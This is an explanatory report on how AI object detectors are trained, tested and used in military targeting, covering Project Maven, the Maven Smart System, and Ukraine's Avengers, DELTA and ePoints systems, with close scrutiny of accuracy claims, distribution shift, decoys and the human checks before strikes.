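Developers test a model on labelled frames that they kept out of its training. How they split the frames can greatly change the result. Suppose a drone circles a howitzer for a minute. If the frames are split at random, almost identical ones end up in both training and the test, so a model that has only memorized that howitzer can score well. It is fairer to put all the frames from a flight in either training or the test. Testing on footage from a region or season that wasn't in the training data is harder still, and a better guide to how the model will perform when an army moves.

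Maven's team also struggled to decide what score was good enough. Manson says they had no baseline for human analysts' performance, so they could not easily tell whether an algorithm was better or worse than the people it was meant to help. They argued the comparison was unfair anyway, because software could search areas far too large for any analyst and pass on what it found for a person to check. This is a reasonable defence of an error-prone search tool if someone has time to check its results.

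Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, recounts that special operators in Somalia found Maven's first software useless and disconnected it. In 2021 and 2022, the programme cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine, according to *Point, click, destroy*. The size of the cut suggests that few of the models were suitable for that war.

Ukraine's approval process is less transparent. RBC-Ukraine's *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine’s Avengers Labs platform* reports the defence ministry's September 2026 statement that more than 30 Ukrainian companies were using the platform and that three developments tested there were being used successfully at the front. The ministry did not give the score those three had to reach or say how many others had failed.

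Approval covers settings such as the score threshold, which someone has to choose before or during use. Manson has argued that talk of policy choices, such as how many civilian casualties are acceptable, shifts responsibility away from the people who design and use the AI. A reviewer of Manson's book in Inside Story disagrees, arguing that a weapon's settings "result from the choices of human designers and human users". The reviewer seems right about detectors, because a commander who accepts a 0.5 threshold also accepts a certain mix of missed vehicles and false alarms, even if nobody says so.

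### Who trains on Ukraine's footage

Ukraine runs a second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, for a narrower purpose. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom* describes it as a secure environment, based on software from the American company Palantir, where Ukrainian firms can train, test and validate models on visual and thermal images of aerial targets. The ministry's *Smart weapons* adds that the images cover different weather, times of day and sensors. The platform's first aim is to help find and intercept attack drones such as the Shahed. More than 100 companies have access.

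A Shahed is in some ways easier to detect than a truck. It has a distinctive shape and often appears against open sky. Ukraine has been closed to civil aviation since the 2022 invasion, so a detector's camera there is unlikely to capture an airliner, though it may well capture a Ukrainian drone or a bird. A good result on Shaheds in the Dataroom would therefore reveal little about how well the same company's software finds vehicles on the ground.

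Ukraine widened foreign access to its battlefield data during 2026. It announced a data partnership with Germany in April. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that a similar agreement on 24 August made Britain the first foreign partner on Avengers Labs. Up to 12 British companies are to train and test models on the platform. *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access* (Singsit, 2026) reports that Denmark signed a letter of intent on defence AI and data in November, which also provides for access to the platform.

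One early British project uses buried fibre-optic cables as sensors to protect military bases, and another concerns low-power chips. These early projects have little to do with recognising tanks. But according to a defence source cited in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026), Britain was also considering the data for "decision support and target identification functions".

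Partners may not download anything from the platform. The rule protects Ukrainian secrets, but it also limits a British company to the platform's own tools when it looks for labelling mistakes. A second difficulty is that Britain may want to use its models outside Ukraine. A network trained on the black soil, tree lines and Russian armour of one war has had no training on other landscapes. The Americans met the same problem when they tried to bring models trained elsewhere to Ukraine.

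### Snow, jungle and sea spray

Maven's early algorithms trained largely on video from the Middle East and nearby deserts, because American drones were flying there. They were erratic even on this terrain. In 2017 they labelled clouds as school buses, and the next year in Afghanistan they mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. They improved, and according to *Point, click, destroy* some models reached a success rate of 70% in Afghanistan. In the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground, the rate dropped to 30%.

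A human would have had no more trouble recognising the people. The errors come from how a network trains. Training adjusts the network's settings to use whatever separates the boxed objects from the rest of the picture, and in desert footage a dark patch with a crisp edge on pale ground may be enough. Training doesn't force the network to rely on features that would also work elsewhere, such as wheels. Researchers call the mismatch between training images and the images a model later processes "distribution shift".

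Snow causes the same problem even within one country. It covers a vehicle's outline and reverses the contrast by making the ground the brightest thing in view. When American forces began using Maven to help Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms failed to recognise objects in the snow, and Manson says detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The Americans brought satellites over to collect more images, including some of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had the vendors retrain their algorithms on them. Scores began to recover, but this took time, and Manson points out that delay is most harmful to an army in the opening days of a war.

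Seasons also have subtler effects. Trees that hide a truck in July may reveal it in January. A thermal camera shows a truck with a warm engine as a bright shape, but a truck that has stood in the cold overnight can be nearly invisible. The Dataroom's sorting of footage by weather, time of day and sensor is sensible because it shows developers which conditions they lack, but it cannot supply pictures of a winter that the cameras have not yet recorded.

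Other failures come from the camera. Manson says one drop of spray can interrupt tracking on a drone boat with a single camera. The United States started a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese ships, and eventually showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer, but a second lens would help more with spray than more images would. CSIS also reports sensors malfunctioning in harsh weather over Ukraine. Smoke causes both kinds of failure, because it hides part of the object and changes how the rest looks.

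### Hidden, repainted and fake vehicles

Sharp-eyed pilots often spot targets that the software on AI-assisted drones misses, according to an anonymous officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces who described battlefield tests to Euromaidan Press. The officer said the army had trained the software on plenty of footage of Russian tanks in fields, but it still missed "quite a lot of stuff." The officer expected this to improve with time. The account includes no figures, distances or weather conditions, but it comes from a user with no obvious reason to understate the software's performance.

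The target's size in the image probably explains part of the gap. CSIS reports that the range of onboard recognition in Ukraine has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and two kilometres in the best conditions. With the modest camera from the last section's example, a truck at two kilometres would be less than five pixels wide, so such ranges presumably depend on longer lenses or larger targets. Context may explain more. A pilot who sees tracks crossing a muddy field and ending at a hedge will look closely at the hedge, but a detector that scores each patch of a single frame may not connect the tracks to the hedge, particularly if its labellers never drew boxes around vehicles they could only infer.

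Deception can produce either kind of error, since decoys are meant to cause false detections and disguises are meant to prevent true ones. Kateryna Stepanenko, a Russia researcher at the Institute for the Study of War, told Euromaidan Press that the Russians put tyres and different coats of paint on their aircraft after Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airbases in June 2025. She said the aim was to confuse software by making the planes look different from the images it had been given. She gave no evidence that this had worked.

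CSIS is more favourable, saying that AI software counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye. But the same study lists difficulty in tracking camouflaged targets among the limitations that hold back wider use. The two statements are compatible if the result depends on the images the developers had collected. A network trained on hundreds of repainted aircraft may recognise the next one more reliably than a network trained only on unaltered aircraft. This is why CSIS also says that the models need continuous updates from the battlefield. Each time the enemy changes its disguises, part of the old training set becomes less useful and the model's test score starts to go out of date.

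A good decoy can also make a detector's test score misleading. If a full-size dummy tank looks like a tank, a human labeller would box it as one, and a test would count the detector as correct for doing the same. A missile fired at the dummy would still be wasted, so whoever decides to fire needs other evidence that the target is real, such as whether the vehicle ever moves.

### The enemy's tank and the farmer's truck

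Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks such as the T-72, and both have used captured vehicles. The Ukrainian ministry refers in its announcements to software that detects "enemy" targets, but doesn't explain how the software tells the sides apart. The labellers may have known that a tank was Russian from where the drone was flying, but if nothing in the picture shows this, the network can't learn to recognise it. The network may instead learn to rely on something that happened to appear with Russian tanks in the footage, such as a type of terrain. Painted markings help only while they are visible, and either side can change them.

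Staff in a headquarters can compare a detection with a map of their own units, but a drone that has lost its radio link cannot get an updated map. Near the front line, the two sides' vehicles may be a few hundred metres apart. Euromaidan Press reports that many Ukrainians, and even some Russians, are wary of autonomous weapons because a false positive can mean an attack on their own side.

One of Maven's leading team members holds the opposite view. Kraus recounts that the team member, who had witnessed a friendly-fire incident in 2011, assured Manson that software would have held its fire, since it might have picked up patterns that the people missed. This may be true of that incident, since software that never tires could detect a marking or a movement that a frightened soldier overlooks. But it does not follow that the machine "can't be worse than a human", and the collapse in the Philippines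 counts against that further claim.

Civilian objects that look like military ones are the more serious danger away from the front. Soldiers drive ordinary pickups and vans, so people labelling front-line footage mark these as military vehicles, usually correctly. The network then learns to give pickup shapes a high score. Over a town, where nearly all pickups belong to civilians, this causes false alarms even if the footage was labelled without error. The consequences are gravest when a weapon's software chooses the target. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that this happened in a Russian drone strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, which a later section examines.

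### How accurate the detectors have been

The first public accuracy figure for Maven was about 80%, for identifying people, vehicles and types of building a week into combat trials. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports the figure, citing the news site Defense One. Kraus, drawing on Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. Both could be true if the first figure was recall, the share of objects found, and the second concerned precision, the share of detections that are correct. Software that finds 80 of the 100 objects in a video but also draws 90 boxes around rocks and shadows has a recall of 80% and a precision of 47%.

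The best-known comparison of the software with human analysts comes from Manson's long report on Maven, which Bloomberg published in February 2024. The report opened with a 2020 exercise at Fort Liberty in North Carolina. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) recounts that the software searched satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target for soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps to confirm. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of the report, says that in tests Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and the corps' human analysts 84% of the time. If those are shares of the objects present, the software missed about 40% of them and the analysts 16%. The summary adds that the training data leaned towards deserts and that success rates fell elsewhere. Manson put them at 10% to 30% in Ukraine, where snow was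 one of the causes of the drop.

These numbers describe models from before or during the retraining for Ukraine, and vendors have since replaced many of them. They also don't measure speed. *Point, click, destroy* describes a case in which American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to see him. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, the software detected him in less than a second. Kraus adds that during a live raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Maven's supporters have good reason to remember such cases, and there is no comparable list of people the software missed. Still, the cases show that people and software overlook different things, so a team using both could do better than the 84% suggests.

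Later evidence on Maven is limited, and no newer public comparison with analysts seems to exist. *Point, click, destroy* reports that long after its deployment in Ukraine, Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. Over an area ten kilometres by ten, that would be 1,000 false detections. If the area held 100 real military vehicles and the software found 70 of them, fewer than 7% of its detections would be correct. Many of the false ones would be easy to discard, such as a "tank" in the middle of a lake, but a person or another program would still have to do it. Manson says accuracy in the newer work on Chinese ships is "not where anyone would want it to be", despite an enormous amount of data.

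In August 2026 the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine announced that a system trained on the Avengers Labs data "detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time" and processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. In *Smart weapons*, the ministry gave the figure as 70% of the enemy equipment shown in video streams in Vezha, DELTA's video module, with 2.2 seconds to detect each item. The second claim is much narrower because it covers only what a drone has filmed, and "equipment" would leave out infantry, who are harder to detect.

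Either way, the figure is a form of recall, and the ministry does not say who counted the targets that the software should have found. If the count came from people watching the same video, it leaves out any tank that they and the software both missed, and the true recall is lower than the reported figure. It is also unclear whether the software must find a vehicle in every frame or only once. A tank that stays in view for ten seconds appears in about 300 frames, so boxing it in just one of them could count as one success or as 299 misses.

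The announcements don't include a false alarm rate. With 100,000 streams a month, even one false alarm per stream would mean more than 3,000 a day. The ministry would have to publish precision as well as recall, from the same test and at the same threshold, before anyone could judge how much work the system saves.

The officer's complaint about missed tanks is consistent with the ministry's figure, because a system that finds 70% of targets misses three in ten, and a pilot would notice that. The two may also have meant different software. The ministry's figure is for a system that processes video feeds inside DELTA, while the officer was describing drones in battlefield tests. Drone makers have to fit a model onto a small onboard computer, often a Raspberry Pi, and the smaller model will usually be less accurate.

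Merlin Hipp's claim that Lancelot Systems' model identifies Russian targets with over 80% certainty is weaker evidence than either. Hipp says the company trained the model on "millions" of videos and on data harvested from the Russians, and expects the next version to match the best drone pilots, including in smoke and bad weather. Hipp is selling the product, and the comparison with pilots is a forecast. Nothing published shows how the current version performs in smoke.

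Very little independent test data exists, though it would settle much of this. Kraus notes that Project Maven has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years, and its budget is classified. The European trial with T-72s is public, but it covered only civilian models. Armies have a fair reason for secrecy, because a list of the conditions in which a detector fails would help the other side. But they could disclose overall recall and false-alarm rates without such a list. The British companies due to join Avengers Labs could be among the first outsiders to test models on Ukraine's own frames, although the frames, and perhaps the results, will stay inside the platform.

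## From drone video to a reported target in Ukraine

Suppose a Ukrainian drone is filming the canvas-topped truck behind Russian lines in eastern Ukraine. The drone's crew can stream the video to Vezha ("tower"), the video module of DELTA, a system that gives Ukrainian units a shared digital map and tools for planning and recording missions. Volunteers fighting Russian-backed forces in the east created DELTA some years after 2014 to replace a slower method. Drone sightings used to reach the artillery through a chain of radio calls, and the target had often left before the guns could fire, according to *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, a New York Times report (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026).

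Not every sighting takes this route. Another program, Kropyva, which first became popular among artillery units, is also one of the three most-used combat systems, according to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*

The fullest public account of the DELTA route is an article for the Modern War Institute by James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter instructor who spent six months with the American mission supporting Ukraine. Andreasen wants the US Army to license DELTA, and he mostly describes the process when it works well. Méheut and Konovalova saw it run less smoothly in an underground command post on the eastern front.

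### From the video to the map

The drone's crew may notice the truck first and report it without software. Otherwise, an operator elsewhere has to spot it. In Andreasen's example, that operator has thirty live feeds on a Vezha dashboard, picked from a larger pool by unit and area. Because nobody can watch thirty videos closely, the Avengers software scans connected streams in the background and flashes an alert beside a feed when it detects a probable vehicle.

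Software can also influence which feeds get attention. The CSIS study of Ukrainian autonomy describes algorithms that rank videos by how much is happening in them, which moves feeds of nearly empty fields down the list. A feed showing only one parked truck might also rank low. There is no public information on who sets the ranking or the score threshold for an alert, or on whether a unit can change either.

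The operator who opens the alert sees the live video, knows where the crew is flying and can talk to them. The operator can dismiss the alert or accept part of it. Andreasen writes that people label an object only as far as the evidence allows, perhaps as "car" or "howitzer", and as friendly, enemy or unknown. The truck in our example might be entered as "truck, unknown", which lets the operator keep the detection without endorsing a guess about whose truck it is.

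The software may already have made that guess. On the screens that Méheut and Konovalova saw, coloured frames marked Russian soldiers in red, Russian equipment in green, Ukrainian forces in blue and doubtful cases in orange. The reporters do not explain what the colours are based on. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, told Nover in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that software had once classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. People noticed the error, and nobody was killed.

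When a red frame appeared around a soldier running along a tree line, a duty officer typed in the soldier's coordinates, and a diamond appeared on the maps of every unit in the area. One person seems to have confirmed and reported the detection in a single step. Neither account mentions a rank or qualification that this person needs, or a second reviewer who has to agree. Neither explains how the operator converts a position in the image into coordinates, or how large an error is acceptable.

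Each symbol on the map has a record, which can hold the image or video, the label, the location and time, earlier sightings, and the name or handle of whoever reported the object. Other users with permission can open the evidence and message that person, and intelligence analysts can correct the entry later. This is an advantage over a grid reference read out on the radio, because the next person can look at the object themselves instead of relying on someone else's description.

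But a wrong label reaches everyone just as quickly. Andreasen himself lists stale tracks, duplicate reports and conflicting classifications among the failures that units should train for. Troops add more than eight million objects to the map every month, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*. That is about three a second, so most entries probably get little further scrutiny.

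### Who gives the order

In Andreasen's account, the commander responsible for the area decides whether to strike. Higher headquarters set priorities and restrictions in advance and can follow events on the same map, but they need not approve each attack. The commander sees the truck's record and the units within range. The ministry's *DELTA has introduced a module that facilitates the coordination of fire missions* describes a module called Target Hub, which also shows which targets other units are handling and lets users rank and assign targets. The commander can leave the truck alone, ask for another look or save the drones for something else.

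Sources disagree about how far down the ranks this authority reaches. Euromaidan Press' *8th Corps pioneers “Uber” for strikes* describes a three-day wait to strike targets before the corps adopted Target Hub, and links the delay to a Soviet habit of top-down decisions. Military insiders told the outlet that junior officers feared punishment for going against a superior. Andreasen may have seen the better units. The rules that delegate authority are not public, so outsiders cannot tell which officer would decide about a given truck.

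Three attack drones were in the air within minutes of the duty officer's entry. A commander was in the room, but Méheut and Konovalova do not say in their eyewitness report who sent the drones.

None of these accounts mentions a legal adviser, a no-strike list or an estimate of civilian harm. Such checks may happen anyway, and they could be brief on a stretch of front without civilians. They would matter a great deal if the target were a truck beside a farm building. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine states that a human operator makes the final decision on selecting and engaging a target. Bondar told Nover in 2025 that no Ukrainian law or regulation required this. She said commanders kept people in the loop mainly for safety, because the software made too many mistakes.

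The order then goes to a strike crew or an artillery unit. Militarnyi's *DELTA Update Will Allow to Plan UAV Crews’ Missions* explains that the commander can plan a drone mission and pass it to the crew in another module, Mission Control. The drone crew can read the truck's record, ask the person who reported it whether it has moved, and watch their own video on the way in. A pilot who sees a red cross on the canvas can turn away while still connected to the drone. (A later section covers drones that steer themselves on the final approach.) An artillery crew has no video of its own and depends on someone else's drone. The sources describe no formal procedure for either crew to refuse a target.

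### What the ministry's figures leave out

According to the ministry's 2026 figures, Avengers detects 70% of visible enemy equipment, takes 2.2 seconds per item and processes more than 100,000 video streams a month.

The first two figures are at least a year old, since the ministry had already presented them at a London conference in 2025, in *Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds*. Their wording has changed since then. In 2025 UNITED24 Media quoted a minister, Shmyhal, as saying that the software identified 70% of "unique enemy equipment units" in an average of 2.2 seconds, and that night detection was still in development. Digital State, a Ukrainian government site, gives the time as "as little as 2.2 seconds", which would make 2.2 seconds the best case rather than the average. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's broader claim in August 2026, about "all enemy targets", covered both day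 and night.

The ministry is probably repeating the result of one old daylight test, because software that had gained night detection and a year of new training footage would be unlikely to score exactly 70% and 2.2 seconds again. The word "unique" suggests that a tank counts once, however many frames it appears in, but the 2026 announcements are unclear on this.

The missing false-alarm rate is harder to excuse, because the ministry presumably has one. According to CSIS, the Avengers team keeps a separate set of test images, including camouflaged and repainted tanks, partly to measure false positives. CSIS gives a false-positive rate of 1.6% for Zvook, a network of microphones that listens for drones and missiles and reports them to DELTA. Without an equivalent figure for Avengers, outsiders cannot tell whether an operator with thirty feeds gets a false alert once an hour or once a minute.

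The 2.2 seconds end when the software makes a detection. The operator still has to notice the alert, look at the video, choose a label and publish it, and no public source reports how long that takes. A battalion chief of staff told Méheut and Konovalova that the time from a unit's report of a target to the first artillery rounds had fallen from at least 20 minutes to between three and five. That measurement also leaves out the operator's check, which comes before the report.

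DELTA carries more than 75,000 streams a day, or about 2.25 million a month. If the ministry counts streams the same way in both announcements, the third figure means that Avengers processes between 4% and 5% of them. The counts may not be comparable, since a year earlier, in *Over 50,000 video streams monthly*, the ministry counted only streams from fixed-wing drones. A low share would also fit CSIS's finding that the team rations computing power. When the team analyses recorded video, it uses the software only for blurred or high-altitude footage and leaves the clearer footage from low-flying drones to people. The software might therefore never process a small quadcopter's footage of a truck.

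No outsider has audited any of these numbers, according to DroneXL (2026). The ministry's summary of an independent assessment of DELTA, Vezha and Avengers, *Independent assessment confirms DELTA remains compliant with all cybersecurity standards after scaling*, covers more than 160 information-security requirements but not accuracy. Germany may not be able to verify the numbers either. It signed a letter of intent in November 2026 to become DELTA's first foreign user, but its access will not include Ukrainian combat data (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine’s DELTA*, 2026).

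### Proving the hit

An exploding drone's video stops on impact, so a second drone has to film the target afterwards. The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) describes two such videos from April. In the first, an attack drone closes in on a Russian soldier until the picture cuts out. In the second, a surveillance drone zooms in on his body.

The unit submitted both videos for points. Under the Army of Drones Bonus programme, or ePoints, units earn points for confirmed strikes and spend them on equipment in a state online marketplace. Each claim needs at least two supporting videos. *How Ukraine Gamified Drone Warfare* (Shuster, TIME, 2025) reported that a tank was then worth 40 points and a heavy Vampire bomber drone cost 43. Mykhailo Fedorov, who devised the scheme and later became defence minister, said in 2026 that about 95% of drone units had joined (Censor.NET,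 *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered*).

Shuster writes that a board of experts and officers checks every strike at the end of the month, and it can presumably reject a claim. The founder of one drone unit told him that the videos stop units from inflating their results. That seems plausible, and video is an improvement on a written report. But the units choose what to film and submit, and they have a material interest in the board's decision. The ministry does not publish the board's standard of proof or the share of claims it rejects.

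The workload also raises doubts about how thorough the checks can be. The ministry counted 200,218 confirmed drone strikes in June 2026, up from 105,798 in January. Checking June's videos at five minutes per strike would take about 100 full-time reviewers. The ministry lists assessing strikes among the uses of AI, but it does not say whether software does part of the board's work.

The published accounts also do not say that the board asks whether a strike was lawful. In the Post's example, the soldier throws his hands above his head and then begins to run. The Post does not suggest that he was surrendering, and a man running away usually is not, but a legal reviewer would still want to examine that moment. Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* argues that a points system can encourage soldiers to obey the law of armed conflict if its designers build it within that law. The board could use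 the videos to identify unlawful attacks and withhold points for them, but no source reports that it has done so.

### How results change the next choice of target

Crews get the quickest feedback from the target's own record. An officer showed Méheut and Konovalova the entry for a Russian howitzer, which listed when troops first saw it, how often they had attacked it and which units had tried. With that history, the next crew can avoid hitting a wreck or repeating a failed approach. When the first drone missed the running soldier, the duty officer sent the location and the video of the attack to two other units within minutes so that they could try.

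Over weeks, commanders can use the results in Mission Control to compare methods. RBC-Ukraine's *Зростання в 9 разів*, citing the ministry, reports that troops entered over 1.8 million mission results in September 2026, up from about 196,000 a month at the start of the year. The results cover reconnaissance and supply runs as well as strikes. Much of the growth probably comes from better record-keeping, because the module replaced paper forms during that period.

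Points influence target choice more directly. Fedorov told Shuster that after he raised the reward for killing a soldier from four points to six, "the kill count doubled in a month". Officials later doubled the reward to 12 and made enemy drone pilots worth twice as many points as infantrymen. It is hard to know how much of the rise the points caused. Fedorov was assessing a scheme he had invented, and the head of the agency behind it told The Washington Post that Russia had pulled its vehicles back and was sending small groups of infantry forward, which would have shifted the strikes towards soldiers anyway.

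The truck's chances of being attacked therefore depend partly on a list of rewards that officials in Kyiv can change. A crew with one drone left and two lawful targets in range has a reason to pick the one with the higher reward. DroneXL (2025) reported that the scheme had expanded beyond strike crews to artillery and reconnaissance, so the people who search for targets may have the same incentive. The rewards have also shifted towards people as targets, while the ministry's best-defined detection figure covers only equipment.

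Pavlo Yelizarov, whose unit at first refused to join the scheme, objected that a professional army should have its own ways of judging strikes and deciding who gets more drones. But he conceded to Shuster that the scheme had made drone warfare more efficient.

### Does AI replace 99% of the labour?

The summary of the CSIS study says that AI "replaces 99 percent of human labor" in some tasks. The sentence lists drone footage analysis, target recognition, tracking, navigation, and sound and text analysis, but the 99% may apply only to sound and text analysis. The summary gives no calculation for the figure. The study's chapter on Vezha, however, says that human operators still did most of the classifying and logging of events in video, although the software's share was growing.

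A figure near 99% is believable if it counts only watching or listening. No army could post people with headphones across the roughly 20,000 square kilometres that Zvook covers. If each of Avengers' 100,000 monthly streams lasted half an hour, they would total 50,000 hours of video. But "replaces" is the wrong word for much of this work, because most of those hours would have gone unwatched without the software, as American drone footage did before Maven.

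People also still seem to put most objects on the map. In an earlier announcement, *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*, the ministry said Avengers detected 12,000 vehicles and other pieces of equipment a week, or about 52,000 a month. Even several times that number would be a small share of the eight million objects that troops now add each month, although the counts come from different times and the second includes far more than vehicles.

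Some of the work has moved to new tasks. A dedicated team continuously labels new footage so that the detector keeps up with changes at the front, and people have to verify the stream of videos that the points scheme generates. In the command post on the eastern front, duty officers typed data into laptops, one of them wearing three headsets.

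## From a detection to a strike order in a headquarters

If an American drone had filmed the canvas-topped truck, analysts would probably have seen it on the Maven Smart System, which US headquarters use to find targets, keep lists of them and order strikes. Palantir builds the system for the Pentagon, and it grew out of Project Maven, the 2017 effort to help analysts with drone video. A Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. A wider licence took effect on 1 October, and *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Marines are opening the system to more of their people.

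Much of what outsiders know about the system's screens comes from demonstrations by the Pentagon and Palantir, which naturally show it working well. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) describes watching soldiers and developers at an exercise but leaves out operational details because US forces still rely on the system.

### From the data feeds to the strike order

The process starts from a map in the Maven Smart System. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into the system in 2024 and has added more since. The system can combine drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Analysts used to consult these in separate systems, and sometimes carried printouts from one terminal to another. The Maven system limits what each user sees by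 role and clearance, so two officers looking at the same farm may see different evidence.

Vision models then search the images. When one detects the truck, a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen. Without this step, most images would go unseen. A technology chief at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

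An analyst then confirms or corrects the label. CSIS calls this step "quick and straightforward" but does not say what the analyst must look at before deciding, or whether a second person checks the decision.

If the analyst accepts the detection, the truck can go on a list of targets. Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 targets a day*, a summary of Katrina Manson's reporting, describes a screen called the Target Workbench, where operators approve or disapprove targets and rank them by priority. "Approve" here could mean either accepting the truck as a valid target or authorising an attack on it, which US doctrine treats as separate decisions.

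The software also ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could reach the truck. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, users compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* calls this feature the AI Asset Tasking Recommender and says it also considers the type of munition and the position of friendly forces. Suppose a jet with a large bomb is ten minutes away and a drone with a small missile is twenty-five. A ranking by time puts the jet first, but an officer worried about the farmhouse might prefer to wait for the drone. These accounts don't list expected harm to civilians among the criteria, though they may be incomplete.

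Someone with authority then has to approve the strike. Probasco writes that the software carries the request through the chain of command. In CSIS's account of the demonstrations, the user simply selects a weapon and orders the strike. Both descriptions can be accurate if that user already has the commander's approval, but a demonstration can make it look as though one person made a decision that involved several.

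The order can go out digitally. Sandboxx reports that Maven first sent fire orders to a HIMARS rocket launcher in a 2020 test, and that by 2023 it could pass missions to the Army's artillery software during operations run from Qatar. After the strike, staff watch the result through the same feeds and store their damage assessment in the same system.

### Vision models, platform and language models

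News reports often refer to all of this as "Maven's AI", but it combines three kinds of software with different weaknesses.

The vision models that draw the boxes are older than the platform, and early users saw their output in the programs they already used to watch drone video. According to Kraus, Project Maven began work on a dedicated display in 2018 with partners including Palantir and a Johns Hopkins University laboratory. The models still come from various suppliers. Probasco found that the programme sometimes gave several companies the same vision task to see whose approach worked best, and that users could choose which algorithms to run. The reliability of a yellow box therefore depends on which model drew it, so no single accuracy figure applies to all of Maven.

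The platform, mostly Palantir's work, gathers the data, displays it and moves requests between people. Aalok Mehta of CSIS described it to Pigman as "essentially an overlay". Its typical errors would be in handling reports rather than in recognizing objects. For example, it might show one truck as two because two sensors reported it, or leave the truck on the map an hour after it drove away.

Large language models, the type of software behind chatbots, came later. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks. Users can ask it questions in plain English, search documents and request possible courses of action. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, told Manson that language models can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections. In that role they depend on the vision models. If a detector mislabels the same rock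 as a truck every morning, a language model could wrongly report that a truck regularly parks there.

In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. CSIS could not establish which company's model would replace it. The vision models are separate, so replacing Claude would not by itself make the detections better or worse.

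### The checks before a strike

None of these programs replaces the checks that US doctrine requires. The Joint Chiefs of Staff issued the most detailed public versions of these checks in *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) and *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), both before Maven spread through the armed forces.

The 2015 instruction leaves each regional or functional command to set its own procedures for positive identification. Commands can therefore differ on whether an analyst's click on a yellow box is enough or a second kind of evidence has to support it.

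Staff must also validate the target against the commander's aims, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are a military's own orders on when it may use force. If they fear they have misread what a building is for, they can ask the intelligence agencies to examine the evidence. That review is optional, and the agencies' answer does not bind the commander.

The no-strike list contains places that the law or the rules of engagement protect, such as hospitals, schools, embassies and religious sites. The commander for each region approves it and should appoint one coordinator to manage it. The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps databases of protected places, and a separate centre covers medical facilities. A different list covers valid targets that have conditions attached. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of mobile phone towers that the enemy uses but American forces may also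 need.

To estimate collateral damage, a certified analyst works through up to five levels of increasing detail. The analyst uses tables showing how far each weapon's effects reach, and can change the weapon or the way it is used to reduce the danger. At the fifth level, the analyst estimates casualties using population density tables. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say the decision may not rest "solely" on "a mechanistic or numeric process", nor on casualty estimates alone.

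A military lawyer advises the commander, who makes the decision or delegates it. If the expected damage exceeds the limits set for the region, the request goes up to the secretary of defense or the president.

CSIS's account of Maven does not mention collateral damage estimates or legal review, so parts of the middle column below describe what such software could do, not what Maven is known to do.

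| Check | What software can do | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Positive identification | Support it by finding the truck, suggesting its type and showing other intelligence about the place | Whether the evidence shows an enemy military truck |
| Validation and rules of engagement | Support it by showing the commander's priorities and flagging breaches of fixed limits | Whether the attack serves a purpose and how the rules apply to this scene |
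| No-strike and restricted lists | Shorten it by comparing coordinates with every recorded site | Whether the records are current and whether a protected site is missing |
| Collateral damage estimate | Shorten it by calculating a weapon's reach and looking up population figures | Who is there now, and whether the figures fit |
| Legal advice | Support it by finding the relevant rules and documents | Whether the attack would be lawful |
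| Approval | Shorten it by delivering the request and evidence to the right officer | Whether to attack |

A fast comparison with a list misses any site that isn't on the list. If villagers turned the farm building into a clinic last week and nobody has added it, its coordinates will produce no warning. An analyst who notices stretchers outside can still stop the strike, but only if they have time to look at the building as well as the truck.

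### Targets planned ahead and targets found during an operation

The truck is what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call an unanticipated target, because nobody had it on a list that morning. A headquarters building that has stood for years goes through a much longer process. Analysts open an electronic folder on it, study how it supports the enemy's other forces and choose a precise point to aim at. It moves from a list of candidates to a list of validated targets, and is then weighed against others for a place on the commander's list of priorities, where a cut-off line shows how many targets the available forces can probably attack.

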